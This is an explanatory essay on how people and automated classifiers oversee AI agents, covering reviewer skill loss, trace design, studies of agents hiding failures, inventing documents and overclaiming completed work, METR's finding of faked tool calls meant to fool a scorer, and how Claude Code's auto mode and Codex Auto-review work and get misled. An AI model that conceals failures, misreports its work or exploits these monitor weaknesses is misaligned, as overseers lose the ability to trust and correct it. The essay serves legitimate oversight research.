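Reviewers can miss defects even when they are paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study in which 36 participants oversaw an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They found defects much more often in some tasks than in others, but their confidence stayed about the same.

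These participants were checking work rather than answering approval requests, but the same thing can happen with approvals. A reviewer may read every word of a database command without knowing that it locks a table customers are using. Telling her to pay more attention wouldn't help, because she doesn't know enough to recognise the danger. Reviewers therefore need skill as well as attention, and using agents may gradually reduce that skill.

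### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants, where operators who once controlled a process by hand lose their skill when they only monitor it, and may be out of practice by the time something goes wrong. Their knowledge also becomes harder to recall if they rarely use it. Yet they have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than running it normally. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have.

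The parallel with coding agents is fairly direct. A programmer who has spent years writing database commands can recognise a dangerous one at a glance. If she lets an agent write them all, she gets less practice, and a newcomer who starts with agents may never learn to recognise one. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the concern as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research linking long use of AI systems to weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to recognise abnormalities, though they are arguing a position and ran no new experiment.

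According to Salerno and colleagues, Balepur and colleagues (2026) found that students who used coding agents got more done at first but understood the code less well. This is directly relevant to reviewers, who have to understand code they didn't write. However, it shows that the students failed to gain understanding, not that they lost a skill they already had. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have lower connectivity between regions of the brain. This is weaker support, because brain connectivity during essay writing doesn't show how well someone would judge a delete command a year later.

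People may not notice the change in themselves. In the practitioner survey, 73% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, although 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Salerno and colleagues caution that people usually overestimate their own understanding.

Even an expert who has kept her skills may not know the current situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. An operator who had to act immediately could use only minimal information. A user who receives an approval request is in much the same position. She may have been answering email for an hour and now have only seconds to decide whether a command fits a task whose last thirty steps she hasn't followed.

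Operators in the plants Bainbridge described could preserve some skill by practicing on a simulator or taking manual control for a short period in each shift. The equivalent for a programmer would be to write some of the code herself, but she has little immediate reason to, because the agent is faster and rarely makes mistakes. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

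## Checking an agent's work from its own account

People who never received an approval request, or approved one without reading it, can still check the finished work. By the time the agent reports that it has tidied her folder, the researcher can't get `old_exports` back. But if the agent has also merged two spreadsheets wrongly, she can correct them before she publishes anything. To do that, she has to notice the mistake, and most of her evidence comes from the agent that made it.

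### What the reviewer has to go on

After a run, a reviewer usually has the model's own report of what it did, a trace, some test results and the work itself, which might be a set of files, a piece of code or a full shopping cart. The trace is the record of the agent's steps, reasoning and summaries that the product displays. Test results show whether a program passed certain checks.

Only some of this evidence is independent of the model. The harness logs the tool calls, but the model writes the explanations between them and the final report, which will probably repeat anything it has misunderstood. The computer determines whether the code passes its tests, but the agent may have written those tests. In the Magentic-UI trial, one participant read in the trace that three items had gone into the shopping cart and believed it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked the cart on the restaurant's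 website and found two.

An agent may also tamper with the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts clearly contained faked tool calls. The agents expected the automatic scorer to read their records and were trying out ways to alter them. A model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it acts, is no more reliable, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

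### Long traces and short summaries

The Magentic-UI participants had a full trace with screenshots, but most attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer, usually because of a child's ticket price. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct total. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington state, whose residents pay less. Only two people realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because she happened to be watching at the time.

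Nine of the twelve participants complained that the text, screenshots and plans were too long, repetitive or hard to interpret. Several looked mainly at the final answer, and some checked further only if it seemed unlikely. Checking only unlikely answers doesn't catch an estimated ticket price, because the total still looks plausible.

A shorter trace is easier to read but can omit the mistake. "Find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits, compare with the annual pass" accurately summarizes what the agent did, and the method is sound. But in one of the steps the agent guessed a price, and a summary this brief leaves that out. Few people will read to the end of a trace detailed enough to include every such guess.

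Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary as possible solutions, again with twelve people. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and another was a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. The third was a specification that listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would bring no guests. Participants saw a finished task and decided whether the answer was correct.

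Participants recognised a wrong answer in 9 of 23 attempts with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the specification, which also took the longest. Each design had its own tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides the process. With the specification, participants focused on the result and the assumptions behind it, though some found it confusing without the sequence of steps.

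### A faster check that found no more errors

For their last study, the researchers built an interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot, and a green check mark, a question mark or a red cross indicated whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

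The researchers report their results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the normal variation between individual results:

g = c × (average with new interface − average with old interface) / s

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around their average, and *c* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

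| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments, all tasks | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because the study had only twelve people. The interval for time includes zero, so the interface may not have saved any time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. A *g* of 0.85 is a large effect, but the estimate is imprecise.

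The accuracy result is even weaker than the percentages suggest. They correspond to 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the old interface and 37 with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two additional correct judgments came from correct answers, since participants rejected two of these with the old interface and none with the new one. In this sample, then, the redesign did not increase the number of errors caught, and the people who missed an error were more confident that they were right.

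The check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so the interface showed a green mark beside any requirement that the trace wrongly listed as met. A product that generated its checklist from the trace would also present the agent's error to the reviewer as a confirmed fact. Some people in the HAT-Lab study likewise felt safer after an alert they had failed to act on.

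Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, and many did. This may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. It probably also made reviewers more accurate than they would be in ordinary use, since several said they wouldn't make that effort for everyday tasks.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers have an advantage over someone comparing ticket prices, because they can run the agent's code. *Looks Fine to Me* tested how much this helps by having 36 participants each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but still passed the tests. The instructions had warned participants that the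 tests covered only basic functions.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants repaired 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has a result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor way to identify work that needs a second look.

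The researchers also traced where each attempt went wrong. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In 40 cases they examined a risk that arose from the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They understood the evidence in 30 of those cases and repaired the code in 26. Two more repairs came from less targeted checks. The most common failure was checking without asking what could be wrong, for instance by rerunning an example or telling the agent to check its own code. A list of the requirements that no test had covered might help people who check this way.

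Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This doesn't prove that slower checking works, because repairing a defect also takes time. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

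Feedback may help as well. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. In the second half they more often understood what they found, though they didn't check more often. Practice with the software may explain part of the improvement, since everyone completed the two halves in the same order.

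#### After a visible failure

The researchers also suggest that a visible failure by the agent prompts people to check its work more closely, and that a single success can end this. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

That would fit the earlier research on habituation, but the evidence is weak. The 11 attempts came from only six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. The drop is also larger than expected. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so if the failure briefly raised their attention and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9%. Task difficulty also varied widely, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted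 for this, but six people are too few to show how long renewed attention lasts.

### Seeing only what the agent sees

A reviewer who follows an agent's steps tends to look where the agent looked. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this using web pages with 16 kinds of dark pattern. Dark patterns are designs that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They could approve the agent's actions by letting the recording continue or object by skipping it.

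Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than unsupervised runs for 10 of the 16 patterns. The avoidance rate for pre-ticked boxes, for example, rose from 33% to 80%. The rate was 100% with or without supervision for four patterns, and it fell for two. Participants tended to stop the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This protected them even from manipulations they hadn't recognised.

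Participants also saw less of the page when they supervised the agent. In the interviews, one person described looking only at the product the agent had clicked and not noticing the alternatives. Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then realised on returning to the site that the bags might be too small. Participants reported noticing no manipulation after 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. With 176 tasks in each condition, the seven-point gap could easily be chance, so the interviews are better evidence that attention narrowed.

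Supervisors don't account for all of the improvement in avoidance either. In an earlier phase, Operator had avoided 11 of the patterns without help and had stopped to ask the user about the other five. The supervised runs avoided the manipulation at least 90% of the time for those 11, but between 25% and 82% of the time for the five it had asked about. Each figure comes from about eleven people, but the result is worrying because people did worst on the decisions that the agent was designed to leave to them.

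### When the agent reports work it didn't do

An agent's account can also describe work that never happened. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents based on 11 models on 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as instructed, so an honest agent would have reported the problem. In some tasks, the tool for reading files was broken. In others, the agent had to download a document but had no download tool, or the document didn't exist.

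On average, the agents failed to report a broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases and a missing download tool in 72%. When the requested document didn't exist, they concealed this in 61% of cases, and in 45% they made up a file and presented it as the real document. In one example, an agent looked for the dose of a drug, recorded that it had found none, and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

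The invented files are especially hard for a reviewer to detect. Someone who doubts the final report may check it against the supposedly downloaded document and be reassured when the two agree, although the agent wrote both. To discover the problem, she would have to look at the original source or the harness's log of the failed download.

Guo and colleagues call this behaviour "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their managers. Their definition requires only that the agent report success where the record shows failure, so it doesn't depend on whether the model intended to mislead. They also told three of the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, which reduced concealment from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. Such an instruction is easy to add and clearly worthwhile, but concealment remained common. Requiring answers in a fixed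 format made concealment more frequent, perhaps because the format left no obvious place to admit failure.

#### Newer models and possible tasks

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and most users don't give their agents impossible tasks. Smyth and colleagues tested 12 newer models on work they could have finished. The agents had to review a set of files, for example to decide whether a payment service was ready for release, and report how they had done the review. The researchers then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the model had seen a single line unique to it.

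In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

A user sees only the report, so she needs to know how likely it is that an agent at least glanced at every file when its report mentions no gap. The agents covered every file in 366 runs and misled the reader in 622, so for these 988 reports the chance was about 37%.

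Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had reviewed everything. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the remaining incomplete ones were still misleading, depending on the model.

These aren't everyday error rates. The study used only five scenarios, and the researchers chose large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly with Claude Opus, which could have biased the comparison between companies. But the tasks were ordinary, nobody sabotaged the tools, and the files fitted within the amount of text each model can process at once.

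Other recent work suggests that an admission of failure deserves more trust than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, agents admitted partial completion or failure in 21 reports, none of which conflicted with the records. Nine reports did conflict with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. In four of these, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated success. In one case, the agent had to create the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. After two tests passed, it announced that all tasks were complete, but under one condition its code stopped before creating the indexes.

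Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause the problem. If human or automated graders see only a model's final report, a confident claim of completion may score better than an honest account of what is missing. Smyth and colleagues haven't tested this explanation, but OpenAI has given a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

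That training has had mixed results. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 never concealed that a document didn't exist, but it often concealed that a download tool was missing. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Perhaps the models learned to admit that a task is impossible but not to admit that they stopped before finishing a long, tedious one.

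### More work than people can review

An agent's claims matter more when nobody has time to check them. Software developers normally submit proposed changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges them into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year.

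Among the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
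|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of proposals the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He et al. describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. If hurried reviewers had let through many changes that quickly broke the product, reverts should have become more common, so the figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

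The merge rate and the share of reverts are much weaker evidence of the quality of the reviews. A merge rate, like an approval rate, stays high when nobody reads anything. Somebody reverts a change only after noticing a problem and deciding to undo the whole change instead of correcting it, so defects like the ignored refunds could remain in the program for months without affecting either figure. The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises, if the total number of pull requests grows faster. The number of reverts per developer did go up. He and colleagues make most of these points and note that their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain.

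The falling share of commented reviews doesn't prove carelessness either. If the percentages apply to the same starting period as the growth in volume, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026. People would have commented on a larger number of changes, about 65 of the later 310 compared with 39 of the first 100. But the number that no person reviewed would have risen from about 11 to 99. Whether that was dangerous depends on which changes people didn't review and what the AI tools caught, and the study measured neither.

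Other evidence is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those without detectable AI use, which may mean that reviewers paid less attention to all code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that teams merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, although those from four of the five agents studied attracted more comments. The additional comments could mean that reviewers read more closely, or just that the changes were harder to understand.

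## Automated reviewers in place of the person

At the company that He and colleagues followed, AI tools were reviewing more code changes than people were by April 2026. Some agent products also replace the person earlier, with an automated reviewer that checks actions before they run. An automated reviewer doesn't tire as requests repeat, and it can answer at any hour. But it can misjudge an action, and it sometimes has less information than the person it replaces.

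Anthropic and OpenAI have both documented an automated reviewer in detail. Anthropic previewed auto mode in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and all users could choose it from July. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

Suppose the researcher types "tidy up this folder" and her agent proposes to delete `old_exports`. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness first checks the rules she has set. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for sensitive files such as Claude Code's settings. Nearly everything else, including the delete command, goes to a second model called the classifier, which is normally Claude Sonnet 5.

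Claude Code sends the classifier the researcher's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except those that only looked something up. The harness removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because an attacker's text would arrive through them. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier got worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request.

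A drawback of this design in the researcher's case is that even if the agent has opened the folder and found last year's survey data, the classifier doesn't receive what it found. Claude Code makes one exception, for commands that would discard unsaved work. It first checks the project's version history and passes the classifier a note on whether the project contains changes not recorded there. That could show that something is at risk, but not that it is the only copy.

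The classifier also has an advantage over a person who sees one command at a time. If the agent writes deletions into a script and then asks to run it, the classifier has the script's text from the earlier tool call and can judge that text instead of the file name. This doesn't help with a script that was already in the folder, because the harness doesn't show the classifier the contents of files that the agent reads.

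#### What it refuses

Anthropic sorts the classifier's rules by what can override them. A user's request can't override a hard deny. The built-in hard deny blocks sending sensitive data to an outside destination, so to do that the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Other rules block actions such as deploying to production or irreversibly deleting files that existed before the session. The user can override these only by explicitly requesting the exact action. "Tidy up this folder" therefore shouldn't be enough to delete `old_exports`, but "Delete `old_exports`" would be. The survey data would then be lost even though the classifier worked as intended.

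The classifier works in up to two stages. A fast check decides whether to block each action, erring towards blocking. A slower check then reasons about the actions that the fast check flagged. In March, Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls by mistake, which would make the product tiresome to use. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

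With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the shared version history.

#### When it returns the decision to a person

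When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once she approves an action. Users can't change these limits. In the terminal, if nobody answers a request to delete something like the user's home directory within two minutes, the software refuses the command.

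An unattended run may have nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic ended such a run when it reached the limit, and described the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work to a few false alarms, but it also gives a misbehaving agent more attempts.

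A limit that a person states in conversation is less durable than a rule she configures. If she tells the agent not to upload anything until she has checked it, the classifier blocks uploads even where its default rules would allow them. But both the classifier and the agent can lose that instruction when the harness condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must stay in force.

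#### Beyond coding

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. A version already worked in the web browser. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, it is the default in one of the browser extension's two side panels, where it goes back to asking the user at each step if it keeps blocking actions. The guide advises users to stay close, or to approve actions manually, when the work involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

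Anthropic notes that its published safety data covers only Claude Code. Coding is a relatively forgiving place to test an automated reviewer, because programmers usually keep old versions of their files. Nobody can take back a sent email, so the results for code are weaker evidence about an agent that handles email.

### How Codex Auto-review differs

With OpenAI's Auto-review, the agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate Codex agent answers the requests to go beyond it that would otherwise go to a person. *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes this as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions.

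| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, network access and changes outside the project | Requests to do something the sandbox or policy doesn't already allow |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls | Those, plus relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| After repeated refusals | The user gets approval requests again after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's current turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
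| The call that deletes `old_exports` | The reviewer should block it unless the user named the folder | It runs without review if the sandbox lets the agent write there |

OpenAI's reviewer can take account of what the agent found and can occasionally look things up itself, but this means it reads material that an attacker may have written. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning from the reviewer. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

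*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted a person for approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other 3, so people had 3 decisions to make instead of 720.

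Like the 97% rate for human reviewers, Auto-review's 99% approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions got through. To measure that, OpenAI constructed cases in which an agent overreached, and Auto-review refused 90.3% of them. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could do damage inside the sandbox or make requests that look harmless.

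### What a person adds

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers allows a direct comparison between human and automated review, because auto mode evaluated the same dangerous commands as the testers. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Subtracting these from the totals gives the number of commands both blocked and the number both allowed.

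| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the software had stopped every command that either reviewer objected to, it would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added about half a percentage point.

The testers also did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, where they were most needed. They refused 5.2% of the commands it allowed and 14.6% of those it blocked. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. When two reviewers overlook the same things, they catch less together than their separate catch rates would suggest.

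The table doesn't show that a person is useless beside an automated reviewer, because these testers answered every request themselves. Someone who receives two requests a day about her own work might read both. Suppose she catches a share *x* of the dangerous actions that the classifier allows:

combined catch rate = (937 + 116*x*) / 1,053

If she caught 17%, the rate among testers who saw the command early in the session, the result would be 90.9%. If she caught half, it would be 94.5%, and the number of misses would fall from 116 to 58.

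The person can catch actions that the classifier wrongly considers safe only if the software asks her about them. The fallback to her after repeated blocks doesn't help, because it shows her the kind of action that the classifier already blocks. Some other rule has to select what she sees, such as one that sends her every change to a production system.

Without such a rule, she would be looking for something very rare. If 2 in 1,000 actions are dangerous and the classifier removes 89% of those, about 1 in 4,500 of the remaining actions is dangerous. People overlook rare targets more often than common ones, and in Yan's study, people who received fewer requests approved more of the unwanted actions. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether people pay more attention when they are rarely interrupted, though that is a reasonable hope.

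### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

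Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested. Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real work, where users had something to lose. But three features of the method make it hard to say how much of the gap auto mode caused.

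The percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they could differ even if both modes produced seriously harmful sessions at the same rate. For example, if each mode produced 63 such sessions out of the same total, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode might be flagged more often because longer sessions contain more that looks suspicious. The flagging could equally have made auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions in each group nor the share that its systems flagged.

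Users also chose their own mode, and they may be more likely to choose manual review for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more production-level damage even if their reviewers are excellent. Randomly assigning users to modes would have removed this problem, but a company can't easily do that when its customers' live databases are at stake.

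Finally, the grading depends on a model judging whether the user consented, which is the judgment the classifier most often gets wrong. If the classifier allows a deletion because it mistakes a vague remark for permission, the grading model may make the same mistake and record the deletion as something the user asked for. The miss would then not be counted in the 2.4%. A sample of sessions graded by people would show whether this happened, but Anthropic reports none.

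### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models before their release, worked with Anthropic for two weeks to test auto mode. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier blocked them. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot, meant partly to develop a method for testing such monitors.

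Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

The withheld attacks are better evidence because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to them. On these attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If its miss rate on them also started at 12%, it fell to nearly 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in normal use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points.

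A study conducted independently of Anthropic found a far worse figure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 tasks that deliberately left unclear how much the user had authorised. The system failed to stop 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. Many of them were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier.

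The 81% and the 11% that auto mode missed in the tester experiment measure different things. In the tester experiment, every command was clearly dangerous and the classifier judged every one. Ji and colleagues tested the whole system on unclear requests, so their figure includes harmful actions that went unreviewed. Their figure isn't an everyday rate, because most requests are less ambiguous than theirs and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But people do give agents vague instructions, and an automated reviewer can't catch harmful actions that the harness doesn't send it.

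### Whether to replace the reviewer

The argument for replacement is strongest for people who already use bypass mode or approve everything, since they give up no real protection. It also holds when agents do more work. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, and an engineer at Nuro runs three or four sessions at once. More work creates more chances for harm, but the testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. If those rates held, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for auto mode to miss as many as the testers did.

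Anthropic concedes that the same switch may be a loss for someone who reads every request carefully. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't work. The day after Anthropic announced the new default, he pointed to the 11% that auto mode missed and asked for more independent confirmation of its resistance to prompt injection. He was especially concerned about a software package whose instructions tell the agent to install a second, malicious package as an ordinary set-up step. He didn't see how any version of auto mode could recognise that. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage even when every reviewer is fooled.

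Another objection is that the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. Both companies use one of their own models to check another, and if Claude Code can't use Sonnet 5, it generally falls back on the model that is running the agent. Removing the agent's explanations prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer, but it doesn't help if both models independently interpret "clean up" too broadly.

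A test with invented dangers can miss errors that the agent and its reviewer share, because the agent would have recognised and avoided many of those dangers. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach. Shared errors may not explain the difference, because the two sets contained different kinds of action. The real cases are still the better guide to accidents, because they are actions that an agent actually proposed.

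Most of the favourable figures also come from the companies selling the product. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs evaluation and worked with Apollo Research on the pilot. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes a monitoring tool that Apollo is building for coding agents, so Apollo also has a commercial interest in the field, though no obvious reason to favour auto mode.

Some of the vendor's evidence is weaker than it looks. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions contained a block, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier works. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 tool calls would have a 9.5% chance of at least one mistaken block even if nothing dangerous happened. The count would be useful evidence about safety only if it separated justified blocks from mistaken ones.

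Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A user can stay in auto mode and add an ask rule for such changes, but these rules match the wording of a command. In Anthropic's example, a rule for uploading code doesn't apply if the agent adds an option in the middle of the command. For a firmer check, Anthropic suggests a hook that inspects the full command.

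Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article instead limit auto mode when the agent communicates with other people. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. The Nuro engineer returns to manual approval when the agent comments on a colleague's code.

It is less clear who is responsible for an action that the classifier wrongly allows. The Gusto engineer says "you're still responsible for what happens". That is easy to accept from someone who chose his settings and knows when to change them, but harder to apply to a user who had auto mode on by default and learns of a deletion only after the classifier has approved it.

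## Designing supervision and testing whether it works

A user who learns of a deletion only after the classifier has allowed it can't prevent it, however careful she is. She lacks causal power, the first of four conditions that Sarah Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The others are epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the job. An organisation can apply them by asking four questions about the agents it runs.

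### Four questions about a deployment

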